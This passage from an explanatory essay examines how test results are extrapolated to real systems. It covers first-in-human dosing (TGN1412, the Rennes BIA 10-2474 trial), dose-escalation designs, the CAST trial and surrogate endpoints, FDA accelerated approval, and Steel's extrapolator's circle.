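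European regulators adopted this approach in a 2007 guideline. They told developers of high-risk drugs to calculate a MABEL as well as a dose based on harm in animals, and to start with the lower of the two unless they could justify a different dose. The regulators revised the guideline in 2017, after a trial in Rennes went wrong, and added much more advice about raising the dose after the first one.

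MABEL doses can be needlessly low because developers often base them on the most sensitive laboratory test. For one cancer drug, the developers chose 1 picomole per litre, the lowest concentration with a detectable effect in any test, although the drug killed the most tumour cells at 100 to 1,000 times that concentration (*An approved in vitro approach to preclinical safety and efficacy evaluation*).

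A very low first dose is a particular problem for people with advanced cancer, who may not live long enough to join another trial. *First in human dose calculation of a single-chain bispecific antibody targeting glioma* describes a drug for brain tumours that its developers expected, from their animal results, to work at about 10,400 times the MABEL. Dividing that dose by a safety factor of 10 would have given a first dose 1,040 times the MABEL. If doctors instead started at the MABEL and doubled the dose for each new group, the first 14 groups would all receive less than the dose expected to work.

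One reply is that the expected working dose is also estimated from animals, and may be just as wrong as TeGenero's safe dose. Doctors can also raise the dose in larger steps while it is still too low to have any effect, so a low start need not add 14 groups. The 2017 guideline partly supports the criticism, with a warning that a first dose far below the expected active dose may not be appropriate for patients. Sims likewise recommends deciding case by case, and would allow more than 10 percent occupancy for an activating drug that is already well understood.

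MABEL doesn't always give a much lower dose, either. For ERY974, another cancer drug that activates T cells, the MABEL was 4.9 nanograms per kilogram and the dose based on harm in animals was 3.2, so the developers chose 3 (*Determination of starting dose of the T cell-redirecting bispecific antibody ERY974*). For TGN1412 the two methods would have differed by a factor of 1,600. Such a large disagreement gives developers a good reason to check whether the animals are a poor guide before they dose anyone, though it doesn't prove that they are.

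### TGN1412 returns as TAB08

TeGenero filed for insolvency in July 2006. A Russian company later took over the antibody, renamed it TAB08 and began a new trial in healthy volunteers. Laboratory work had suggested that a low dose might activate regulatory T cells without causing a cytokine storm.

The first volunteers received 0.1 micrograms per kilogram, a thousandth of the London dose. By the formula above, this would occupy about 1 percent of their CD28 receptors. Doctors then raised the dose in steps to about 7 micrograms per kilogram. Nobody had a cytokine storm. The volunteers' blood contained more IL-10, a cytokine that restrains inflammation, which is some evidence that the regulatory T cells responded as TeGenero had hoped. The company behind this trial later tested the antibody in patients with rheumatoid arthritis.

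## The Rennes trial and raising doses in stages

A low first dose protects only the people who take it. Doctors still have to find a dose that might treat the disease, so they raise it in steps, much as test pilots work outward from speeds they have already flown. Researchers running a trial in Rennes, France, raised doses this way for six months without serious harm. In January 2016, one volunteer died and others suffered brain injuries.

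### How an early trial climbs

A first trial usually begins with single doses. In a small group, most people take one low dose of the drug and a few get a placebo, so that doctors can tell the drug's effects from ordinary headaches and dizziness. If nothing worrying happens, a new group takes a higher dose. Other groups later take the drug every day for a week or two, again starting low, because a drug that is harmless once may be harmful when taken daily.

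In sentinel dosing, staff treat one or two members of a group first and watch them before treating the rest. Nobody took this precaution in the TGN1412 trial. A stopping rule sets in advance how much harm will halt the dosing. Before each dose increase, a committee reviews the volunteers' symptoms and the drug levels in their blood. Ideally, it also checks how strongly the drug is acting on its target.

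### BIA 10-2474

The Portuguese company Bial developed BIA 10-2474, probably for nerve pain. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, which acts on some of the same receptors as cannabis. Companies had already developed about ten such drugs and abandoned several because they worked poorly, but none had caused this kind of brain damage.

Bial hired a French firm, Biotrial, to run the first human trial. An independent expert committee later reconstructed the trial in *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee (TSSC)* (2016), from the French medicines agency, ANSM. The first dose, 0.25 milligrams, was about 1/400 of the human equivalent of the highest dose that had not harmed animals. In the single-dose groups, one person on the drug and one on placebo were dosed before the others, but in the repeated-dose groups everyone started together.

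| Part of the trial | Dose | People given the drug | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single doses | 0.25 to 100 mg | 48 | None |
| Study of the effect of food | 40 mg | 12 | None |
| Daily for 10 days | 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 mg | 24 | None |
| Daily, stopped after 5 or 6 doses | 50 mg | 6 | One death, four others with neurological symptoms |

On the evening of 10 January, after his fifth dose, one man in the 50 mg group went into hospital seriously ill. Biotrial did not at first think the drug was responsible. At 8 the next morning, it gave the other five men their sixth dose without waiting for the results of his brain scan. It halted the trial that afternoon. The man was brain-dead three days after his symptoms began.

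The other five went into hospital over the next few days. Two still had problems with coordination and memory when they left, two had mild symptoms that cleared up, and one had no symptoms. Nobody can tell how much the sixth dose added to their injuries.

### Why the 50 mg group fell ill

Bial had tested the drug in mice, rats, dogs and monkeys. A few animals on very high doses had brain or nerve damage, and testers had to euthanise several monkeys. *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a review of these drugs, also describes unsteadiness and weakness at doses below the toxic ones. The ANSM committee nonetheless found no signal that should have prevented testing in people. It warned that anyone who searches a large set of high-dose animal studies after an accident will probably find something that resembles the accident.

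The clearer warning was in the volunteers' data. The committee calculated from the animal results that the drug should block FAAH completely in people at 10 to 40 milligrams, but in the trial 5 milligrams blocked it almost completely. The 50 milligram group was therefore taking about ten times as much as almost complete blocking required, and Bial planned to go to twenty times as much.

Once a drug has blocked its target, any extra can bind elsewhere. FAAH belongs to a family of about 300 enzymes, and Bial had tested BIA 10-2474 against only three of the others. The drug was also unselective, beginning to inhibit other enzymes at 50 to 100 times the concentration that inhibited FAAH, compared with about 14,000 times for a similar Pfizer drug. The committee thought the drug had probably either blocked other enzymes in the brain or released a fragment that damaged brain proteins. American and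 European regulators later concluded that off-target effects specific to this drug caused the harm, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*.

This doesn't explain why six people had taken 100 mg at once without harm. The committee thought the drug probably built up in the brain with repeated doses. After a single 100 mg dose, the level in the blood halved about every 10 hours. Suppose the level in brain tissue halves every 48 hours (an invented figure). If a fraction r of each dose remains a day later, the amount present just after the nth daily dose d is d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r).

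| Doses taken | Amount present if it halves every 10 hours | Amount present if it halves every 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg once | 100 mg | 100 mg |
| 20 mg daily, tenth dose | 25 mg | 66 mg |
| 50 mg daily, fifth dose | 62 mg | 140 mg |

With the shorter half-life, 50 milligrams a day looks well within what the single-dose volunteers had tolerated, but with the longer one, the fifth dose takes the volunteers given repeated doses beyond anything tested. Accumulation is plausible, but nobody measured the drug in these volunteers' brains, and its level in their blood was rising only slightly by the fifth and sixth doses.

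The last step was also too large. Biotrial had doubled the repeated dose each time up to 20 mg, then multiplied it by 2.5, to 50 mg. By then the drug's concentration in the blood was rising faster than the dose, but the latest measurements available came from the 10 mg group, two steps below. The committee thought this step probably contributed significantly to the accident, and that the increases should have become smaller as the doses rose.

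### What the inquiries and the new guideline changed

Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Pas de cause identifiée mais trois manquements majeurs* (2016) lists three major failings by Biotrial that the French social-affairs inspectorate identified. Biotrial had not kept itself properly informed about the first man's condition before it dosed the others. It had not told them he was ill, so they could not give informed consent to continue. It did not tell the regulator until 14 January. Biotrial strongly disputed the findings.

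In its final report, the inspectorate found that the authorities had broken no rules in authorising the trial, but it questioned how they had judged the drug's risk, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The government told the Assemblée nationale that the inspectorate did not think the failings justified suspending Biotrial's permission to run trials. France tightened the conditions for authorising first trials in humans and ordered inspections of trial centres that year, Le Quotidien du Pharmacien reported.

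The 2007 European guideline had said little about raising doses beyond advising caution. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) is much more specific:

| | Rennes trial | 2017 guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Start of a repeated-dose group | Everyone together | One person on the drug first, with or without one on placebo |
| Drug levels reviewed before a step | From two steps down | Normally from the step just below |
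| Highest dose for healthy people | Based on harm in animals | Normally within the range that affects the target |
| Steps near the top | Larger | Smaller if drug levels rise faster than the dose |
| Stopping rule | Severe intolerance in four of eight people | One serious reaction, or severe reactions in two people |

The new stopping rule is far more sensitive. If a dose seriously harmed 30 percent of the people who took it, a group of six on the drug would have a 7 percent chance of triggering the Rennes rule and an 88 percent chance of triggering the new one. But the new rule counts only reactions that the drug might have caused, so it still depends on the judgement about cause that Biotrial got wrong on the first night. Under the guideline, companies should also inform participants of a serious reaction before their next dose.

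Sentinel dosing would have helped only partly at Rennes. If the first man had started a day before the others, they would have taken four doses when he fell ill. A two-day lead would have reduced that to three. The limit on the highest dose would probably have helped more, because the target was almost completely blocked at 5 milligrams and there was little reason to go to 50.

### What six people can show

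Suppose a dose harms a fraction p of the people who take it. The chance that six volunteers all escape harm is (1 − p)⁶. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this result, statisticians usually set the chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)⁶ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39

After six people take a dose without harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A completely safe drug would give the same result.

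| People treated, none harmed | Upper limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 84 | 3.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

For larger groups the limit is close to 3/n, where n is the number of people, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

At Rennes, 84 people had taken the drug before the 50 mg group began, but they had not all faced the same risk as the next volunteer. Their number therefore doesn't show that his risk was below 3.5 percent. A single dose of 0.25 mg provides hardly any evidence about the risk of taking 50 mg a day. Only six people had taken as much as 20 mg daily, so even at that dose the upper limit on the risk was 39 percent.

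Small groups are good at revealing harm that is common, quick and related to dose. If a dose injures half of those who take it, there is a 98 percent chance that at least one person in a group of six will be injured. If doctors see the first signs at a low dose, they can stop before the injuries become severe. This probably helps explain why serious harm is rare in healthy-volunteer trials of non-cancer drugs, as *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* reports.

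The same six people have only a 6 percent chance of revealing an injury that strikes one person in 100. Finding such a rare injury takes more people, and smaller dose steps would not help. Delayed harm takes longer observation to detect. Fialuridine's liver damage appeared in week 13, long after a typical early trial has moved to the next dose. When harm accumulates, each day's dose can look safe until the total becomes too much, so doctors need to know how quickly the drug and its effects wear off. At Rennes, the enzyme had not fully recovered 72 hours after a dose, although the drug had almost gone from the blood.

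### The 3+3 rule

Cancer trials usually enrol patients, who may accept serious side effects for a chance of treatment. Their doctors have traditionally looked for the maximum tolerated dose, at which perhaps 30 percent of patients have a side effect bad enough to limit treatment. The best-known method is the 3+3 rule:

- Treat three patients. If none has a dose-limiting side effect, raise the dose.
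- If one does, treat three more at the same dose, and raise it only if none of those three is affected.
- If two or more are affected at any point, stop raising the dose and fall back to the one below.

If the true rate is 30 percent, the chance that none of the first three people is affected is 0.7³, or 34.3 percent. The chance that exactly one is affected is 3 × 0.3 × 0.7², or 44.1 percent, and the chance that none of the next three is affected is again 34.3 percent. The total chance of raising the dose is therefore 0.343 + 0.441 × 0.343, or about 49 percent.

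| True rate of dose-limiting side effects | Chance that the rule raises the dose |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

A dose that seriously affects half the patients still passes about one time in six, and a dose that seriously affects only a fifth of them fails 29 percent of the time. The rule also doesn't use results from other doses, even though results at one dose are evidence about the next.

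### Alternatives to the 3+3 rule

The continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher proposed in 1990, uses the results from every dose. Statisticians start with a curve relating dose to the rate of side effects and update it after each patient or group. The next patients receive the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target.

As a simplified example, suppose they consider three curves equally likely, and two of the first three patients at dose 2 have dose-limiting side effects. Bayes' theorem then shifts the probability towards the harshest curve:

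| Curve | Rate at dose 1 | Rate at dose 2 | Rate at dose 3 | Probability after the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5% | 10% | 20% | 9% |
| Middle | 10% | 20% | 30% | 31% |
| Harsh | 20% | 30% | 45% | 61% |
| Weighted average | 16% | 25% | 38% | |

(The probabilities add up to 101 because of rounding.) Dose 2 is now closest to the 30 percent target, so the next patients would get the same dose. Many doctors would be uneasy about that after two bad reactions in three patients, and real trials often add a rule that overrides the model.

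Interval designs are simpler. In one common version with a 30 percent target, doctors raise the dose if the observed rate at the current dose is below about 24 percent, lower it if the rate is above about 36 percent, and otherwise keep it the same. Two patients in three is 67 percent, so they would go down to dose 1, as they would under the 3+3 rule. Unlike that rule, the interval design would let them return to dose 2 if later patients did well.

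The continual reassessment method usually finds the target dose more often than the 3+3 rule, and good interval designs come close to it. But the method relies on a curve that may be wrong. None of the three curves above allows for a drug that is harmless at one dose and devastating at the next, as BIA 10-2474 seemed to be. All these designs typically count only side effects in the first few weeks of treatment, so a better formula for choosing doses would not reveal later harm.

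### Current advice on cancer doses

Finding the maximum tolerated dose more accurately helps only if that is the right dose to look for. *FDA finalizes guidance on dose optimization studies for cancer drugs* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that the FDA now considers aiming for the maximum tolerated dose outdated. Doing so suited older chemotherapy, which killed cells without much selectivity. Many newer drugs act on a particular target, and once they have blocked it, a higher dose may add side effects without more benefit.

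In August 2024 the agency published its final guidance, *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products*. It recommends that companies find the best dose before they apply for approval, because waiting may expose many patients to a dose they tolerate badly or that works less well than it could (FDA, 2024). Applied Clinical Trials' *Revolutionizing Oncology* (2024) reports that the guidance suggests taking two doses into phase II, the larger trials that follow the first.

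Comparing two doses takes more patients than the 3+3 rule uses. If the higher dose seriously harms 30 percent of patients and the lower one 15 percent, then in groups of 40 they would seriously harm 12 and 6 patients on average. Chance alone could produce a gap that large fairly often, so doctors would also have to weigh how well each dose shrank the tumours and how many patients had to pause treatment.

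## The CAST trial and misleading surrogate endpoints

Tumour shrinkage, which cancer doctors use to compare doses, is a surrogate endpoint. A smaller tumour helps patients only if they live longer or feel better as a result. A surrogate can mislead even when researchers test the right drug in the right patients. The best-known example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987 and tested whether three heart drugs saved lives.

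### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

Many people who survive a heart attack later have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996), report that people with such irregular rhythms have almost four times the usual risk of dying from heart complications, particularly suddenly. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the extra beats well, so cardiologists reasoned that they should prevent sudden deaths.

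The FDA approved the drugs for patients with life-threatening or severely symptomatic arrhythmias. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took them, although nobody had tested whether they reduced deaths.

CAST enrolled people six days to two years after a heart attack. According to Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, doctors first gave the drugs openly to see who responded. Patients entered the main trial only if a drug suppressed their extra heartbeats, and were then randomly assigned to a drug or a placebo.

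This made CAST a direct test of the cardiologists' reasoning. If the drugs failed to save lives, nobody could blame too little suppression of extra beats. The design probably also favoured the drugs, because patients who reacted badly in the first stage never reached the comparison.

In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. The final count, after an average of 10 months, was:

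| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from a rhythm fault | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3 percent on the drugs and 3.5 percent on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The trial continued with moricizine, which was also harmful. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it.

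An ordinary doctor would have had little chance of noticing this. Among 20 such patients followed for 10 months, a doctor would expect one or two deaths with the drugs and perhaps one without. Sudden death is also common after a heart attack, so no single case would have looked suspicious. Non-fatal problems such as fainting were equally common in the trial's two groups.

### How the drugs could cause a worse rhythm fault

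A heart muscle cell fires when sodium ions rush in through channels in its membrane. It then triggers its neighbours, so a wave of firing spreads through the heart. Encainide, flecainide and moricizine block some of these channels. This makes it harder for a stray cell to start an extra beat, but it also slows the normal wave.

After firing, a cell needs about a quarter of a second to recover. The wave normally dies out once it has crossed the ventricles, because the muscle behind it can't fire again yet. But if a heart attack has left a scar, the wave can circle it. Suppose the path around the scar is 10 centimetres long and the muscle recovers in 250 milliseconds (invented but realistic figures). At 50 centimetres per second, the wave gets back to its starting point in 200 milliseconds, while the muscle is still recovering, and dies out. If a drug slows the wave to 35 centimetres per second,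 the trip takes 286 milliseconds. The muscle has recovered by then, so the wave keeps going round, about 210 times a minute. At that rate the heart pumps poorly, and the rhythm can break down into fibrillation, in which the ventricles only quiver.

This is probably not the whole explanation. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that rhythm faults and episodes of poor blood supply were about as frequent with the drugs as with placebo, but more often fatal. Eleven patients on the drugs also died of shock after a new heart attack, compared with three on placebo. A circling wave doesn't obviously explain those deaths. The researchers said in 1991 that they did not know the mechanism.

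Doctors may since have extrapolated too far from CAST. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they wrongly applied its result to people with quite different heart conditions, such as thickened heart muscle. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that CAST's patients also differed from many of today's, since only 19 percent had had angioplasty and another 19 percent bypass surgery to restore their blood supply. A later review of 348 patients on flecainide found no increase in deaths, but this is weak evidence because their doctors had presumably avoided giving the drug to the patients most at risk.

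### Why a correlate can fail

Fleming and DeMets summed up the problem as "a correlate does not a surrogate make" and described several ways a treatment can improve a marker without helping the patient.

The marker may not be on the causal path to the outcome. Extra heartbeats might only be a sign of a badly damaged heart, and suppressing them would then not repair the damage. Similarly, yellow fingers predict lung cancer, but cleaning them doesn't prevent it.

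In other cases the marker is on one causal path, but the disease also harms patients through other paths that the treatment doesn't affect. This may partly explain why shrinking tumours often fails to prolong life. In trials with almost 1,400 bowel cancer patients, tumours shrank in 23 percent of those given the drug leucovorin with standard chemotherapy and 11 percent of those given standard chemotherapy alone, but survival hardly differed.

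A treatment can also affect the outcome through a mechanism unrelated to the disease. Fleming and DeMets consider this the most likely explanation in most cases, and it fits the slowed conduction in CAST. Sodium fluoride is another example. Doctors gave it to women with osteoporosis because it makes bones denser, and women with denser bones have fewer fractures. In a four-year trial with 202 women, fluoride raised the density of the lower spine by 35 percent. But the women who took it had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group. The researchers concluded that fluoride had made the bones brittle.

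Surrogates can also make an effective treatment look ineffective. Children with chronic granulomatous disease get dangerous infections because their white blood cells can't kill bacteria properly. Researchers planned a short trial to see whether the drug interferon-gamma improved bacterial killing, then lengthened it to count infections. The drug cut serious infections by 70 percent but had no detectable effect on bacterial killing, so the original trial would have led the researchers to abandon a good treatment.

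### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test of a surrogate. As *Informed decision‐making* sets it out, the main condition is

λ(t | S, Z) = λ(t | S)

Here λ is the risk of the outcome, such as death, at time t for a patient who has not yet had it. S is the patient's record on the surrogate up to that time, Z is the treatment, and the vertical bar means "given". The equation means that once we know how the surrogate has changed, also knowing the treatment does not change our estimate of the patient's risk. Prentice also required that the surrogate predict the outcome, so that λ(t | S) differs from λ(t), and that a treatment's effect on the surrogate change the average risk.

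The main condition failed in CAST. The placebo group had 21 heart deaths. If suppressing the extra beats had removed all of the fourfold extra risk, the drug group would have had about 5. If the extra beats had been irrelevant and the drugs otherwise harmless, it would have had about 21. The drug group actually had 60, so the treatment must have affected the risk in some way that the extra beats did not reflect.

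Proving that a surrogate meets Prentice's criterion is much harder than proving that it fails. Researchers have to show that the treatment has no effect on the outcome except through the surrogate, and a single trial rarely has enough patients for that, according to *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the criterion a very high and probably unrealistic standard. Even a surrogate that meets it statistically can mislead, because something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome. The criterion is therefore more useful as a definition of what a surrogate should do than as a practical test.

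### Checking across many trials

Statisticians now usually compare many trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. For each trial they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, a, and its effect on the outcome, b. They then fit a line through the results:

b = c + ma

If the trials lie close to the line, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial predicts the effect on the outcome well. The usual measure of closeness is R², the share of the variation in b that the line accounts for.

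This differs from asking whether individual patients with better readings do better. Cancer patients whose tumours shrink generally live longer than other patients, but they might have lived longer anyway. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) discusses 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Across those trials, the correlation between the effect on tumour shrinkage and the effect on survival was only 0.57, so the effect on shrinkage accounted for about a third of the variation in survival benefit (R² ≈ 0.32).

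The early HIV trials are an even clearer failure. Researchers used the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, as a surrogate for progression to AIDS or death. Fleming and DeMets counted the results of 16 large trials:

| | CD4 count improved | CD4 count did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment slowed progression | 7 | 1 |
| Treatment did not slow progression | 6 | 2 |

Half of the treatments worked. Of the 13 that improved the CD4 count, 7 (54 percent) worked, so knowing that a treatment improved the count barely helped researchers predict whether it would work.

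HIV researchers had more success with viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. The virus causes the disease, so this marker is at least on the causal path, and the drug combinations that suppressed the virus for long periods also kept patients alive. But early drugs often lowered the viral load only briefly, and Fleming and DeMets warned in 1996 that a large but short-lived fall could make a treatment look better than it was.

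Blood pressure has also worked well as a surrogate. In 1996 Fleming and DeMets accepted it for low-dose diuretics, which trials had shown to prevent strokes and heart attacks, but doubted that it would work for newer drugs such as calcium channel blockers. By 2020, after many more trials, both cited blood pressure as an example of a properly validated surrogate. DeMets and colleagues still warn that validation applies only to particular drugs or classes of drugs, because a new one may have a harmful effect that the older ones lacked. The best evidence for a surrogate therefore combines many trials with a good understanding of how the new drug works.

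### Approvals based on surrogates

The FDA grants regular approval based on validated surrogates, such as lower LDL cholesterol for preventing heart disease. Since 1992 it has also granted accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions when an unvalidated surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) traces this policy to the HIV crisis, when patients were dying while they waited for new drugs.

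The policy became much more controversial in 2021, when the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm without clear evidence that it helped patients. Three of the agency's advisers resigned, and the manufacturer dropped the drug three years later. In late 2022 Congress gave the FDA power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval and to withdraw failed drugs faster. By 2025 the agency had issued guidance on using these powers and on choosing surrogates.

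Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025), followed 166 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, companies or the agency had withdrawn 30, and 34 were still pending. The confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer for only 34 of the 102 converted approvals. Some of the other drugs may also have prolonged life without the trials showing it, because patients in a comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer worsens. Tibau and colleagues rated the benefit as high in 46 of the 98 trials they could score.

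Liu and colleagues looked at 46 accelerated cancer approvals with more than five years of follow-up. Confirmatory trials showed better survival or quality of life for 20 (Cancer Health) and failed to show either for 19 (Advisory Board, 2024). The record outside cancer is harder to judge. Craven (2025), in *Study: Most nononcology accelerated approval pivotal trials use surrogate endpoints*, reports that of 50 products approved between 2013 and 2024, the FDA had converted 19 to regular approval, 10 of them again based on surrogates, while 28 were still awaiting conversion.

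Some of the early approvals clearly helped. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients an extra 263,000 years of life by 2022. That averages about three and a half months each, a gain small enough to have come from a few very good drugs and many useless ones. The National Pharmaceutical Council, whose members include large drug companies, told Reuters that the policy "is largely working as intended", in a story carried by Newsmax (2026).

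Accelerated approval requires a later check. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study of 385 cancer approvals. Most were regular approvals based on surrogates, which did not require a later check. The share of approvals based on overall survival fell from 40 percent in 2006–2010 to 18.7 percent in 2021–2025, while the share based on tumour response rose from 10 to 42.6 percent.

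In January 2026 the FDA proposed accepting a new surrogate for accelerated approval of drugs for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The surrogate is the absence of detectable cancer cells in a test that can find one in 100,000. Newly diagnosed patients now typically live seven to ten years, so trials that measure survival take a very long time. According to Fierce Biotech's *FDA outlines draft policy on MRD, complete response for accelerated approvals*, two research groups had analyzed many trials and linked the new surrogate to the time before the cancer gets worse, which is itself a surrogate for survival.

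## What the reliable cases had in common

Of the nine cases, Froude's towing tank and step-by-step flight testing have the best records, and people remember the other seven mainly for what went wrong. Seven conditions separate the two groups fairly well:

1. The testers know which variables govern the behaviour.
2. They have checked the result at several sizes, or at several speeds or doses.
3. They have compared earlier predictions with the target system.
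4. The mechanism that would make the target fail also exists in the test system.
5. They measure the quantity that matters and not a substitute.
6. They approach the target in small steps, can step back, and get a warning before serious harm.
7. The thing they test does not behave differently because they are testing it.

The table marks each case by what people had done by the time they relied on the result, not by what investigators learned afterwards. The flight-testing row covers flutter tests at altitude, and the last row covers the reasoning that CAST disproved. Tests on the full-size system, or on patients at the usual dose, count as meeting the second condition.

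| Case | Variables known | Several sizes | Compared with target | Failure can occur in test | Right quantity | Small steps and warnings | Unchanged by testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship hulls | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
| Sines breakwater | Partly | Not met | Not met | Not met | Partly | Not met | Met |
| The two bridges | Not met | Not met | Not met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met |
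| T2 Laboratories | Not met | Not met | Partly | Partly | Not met | Partly | Met |
| Flight testing | Partly | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Thalidomide | Not met | Partly | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met | Met |
| TGN1412 | Partly | Partly | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met | Met |
| Rennes trial | Partly | Met | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Met |
| Heart drugs before CAST | Not met | Met | Not met | Met | Not met | Not met | Met |

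### The disputed marks

The small tests for Sines and T2 both missed the eventual failures, but T2's came closer because the second reaction would have appeared in the flask at a slightly higher temperature. The waves in the Sines tank could never have broken the model blocks.

The bridges and the Rennes trial are both marked "partly" in the same column because their failures appeared only above a threshold. A small crowd reduces a footbridge's damping, and a low dose of BIA 10-2474 enters the body, but neither caused visible trouble until the crowd or the dose was much larger. The Tacoma bridge also gave months of warning, but the motion seen in those months was different from the one that destroyed it.

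TeGenero looked for the right things, illness and cytokines, but in monkeys that could not have the reaction. By contrast, cardiologists studied the heart drugs in patients who could develop the fatal rhythm, but they counted extra beats instead of deaths.

Testing several doses helps only if they cover the range where the effect changes. TeGenero gave macaques at least two doses, but both would have occupied nearly all the receptors, according to the company's own binding figures. Grünenthal gave its mice very large doses of thalidomide without measuring how much reached the blood.

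All nine cases meet the last condition, so they can't show what happens when it fails. Laboratory animals come closest to breaking it because they react to the people testing them, although they aren't trying to pass the test. Johnson's essay in Issues in Science and Technology describes research in which male experimenters, but not female ones, raised stress hormones in mice and rats and dulled their response to pain.

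The table has an obvious weakness, which is that anyone who fills it in already knows how each story ended. Comparisons within a single field are better evidence, because much more stays the same between the failure and the success:

| What misled people | What worked better | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Model dolosse at Sines | Model boulders at San Pedro Bay | The armour could fail in the tank as it did at sea |
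| T2's cooled flask | Sealed calorimeter cells | The reaction could run away in the test |
| Thalidomide in mice | Thalidomide in pregnant rabbits | The limb defects could occur |
| Extra heartbeats | Blood pressure | Many trials had compared the marker with the outcome |
| TGN1412 at 0.1 mg/kg | The same antibody, starting at a thousandth of that dose | Doctors could raise the dose in steps |

### When one condition can replace another

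A shipyard goes straight from a model a few metres long to a ship of 100 metres or more, without building intermediate sizes. It can do this because it has a good theory of waves and friction and a long record of comparing models with ships. Mistakes are also bearable, since the yard pays a penalty for a slow ship, but a slow ship seldom kills anyone.

Flight testers have a less complete theory, but it is usable because damping usually falls before flutter begins, which warns the pilot to slow down. The G650's crew had no such protection on takeoff, and pilots lose it even at altitude if damping drops abruptly.

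Small steps can also make up for a poor test animal. Macaques were still a poor guide to TGN1412's effects in humans when the Russian company took it over, but the company started with a very low dose, which made that matter less. This wouldn't work for a drug like fialuridine, whose damage took weeks to appear.

A long record of correct predictions can partly replace theory. Towing tank engineers rely on such a record when they add a correction based on past sea trials. Some defenders of animal tests similarly argue that the tests work even if nobody knows why. LaFollette and Shanks (1996) reply in *Evading Causal Disanalogy* by imagining that rats and people have reacted alike to 80 percent of the chemicals compared so far. There is an 80 percent chance that they will react alike to the next chemical only if the earlier ones were representative of it. If most of the earlier chemicals belonged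 to one family, the record is a poor guide to chemicals from another.

Even chemicals in the same family can differ sharply in whether they cause cancer. In one set of tests, 35 of 65 aromatic amines caused tumours in rats. One form of benzopyrene causes cancer in several species, while another, which differs only in how its rings are arranged, does not. With ships, a small change to a hull usually makes only a small change to its resistance, so a record of past successes is more useful to a shipyard than to a toxicologist.

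### The extrapolator's circle

Testers trying to meet the first and fourth conditions can't know that a test system contains the mechanism of failure without already knowing something about how the target fails. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

One way to avoid the problem is to assume that a result transfers unless somebody has a reason to doubt it. Steel calls this simple induction and finds it inadequate. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, points out the odd consequence that the less people know about two systems, the easier it is to justify extrapolating between them, because they know of fewer differences.

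Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the test system, stage by stage. They then compare it with the target only at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the result. Often they can save more work by finding a late stage that every effect must pass through. Suppose a substance causes cancer in rats through this chain:

exposure → A → B → C → D → cancer

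If exposure produces the same change at D in human cells as in rats, researchers don't have to study A, B and C in people, because any differences at those stages don't affect the result at D. They still have to assume that D leads to cancer in people, as it does in rats, and that the substance has no route to cancer that bypasses D.

Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds that grow on food. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers did not find the same effect in mice, so they needed to know which animal was the better guide to people. All three species begin to break aflatoxins down in a similar way. Mice then detoxify the product very effectively, but rats and humans do not. The product binds to DNA and causes a particular mutation, which researchers found in living rats and in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was the better model, without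 having to expose people to aflatoxins or trace the whole process in a human body.

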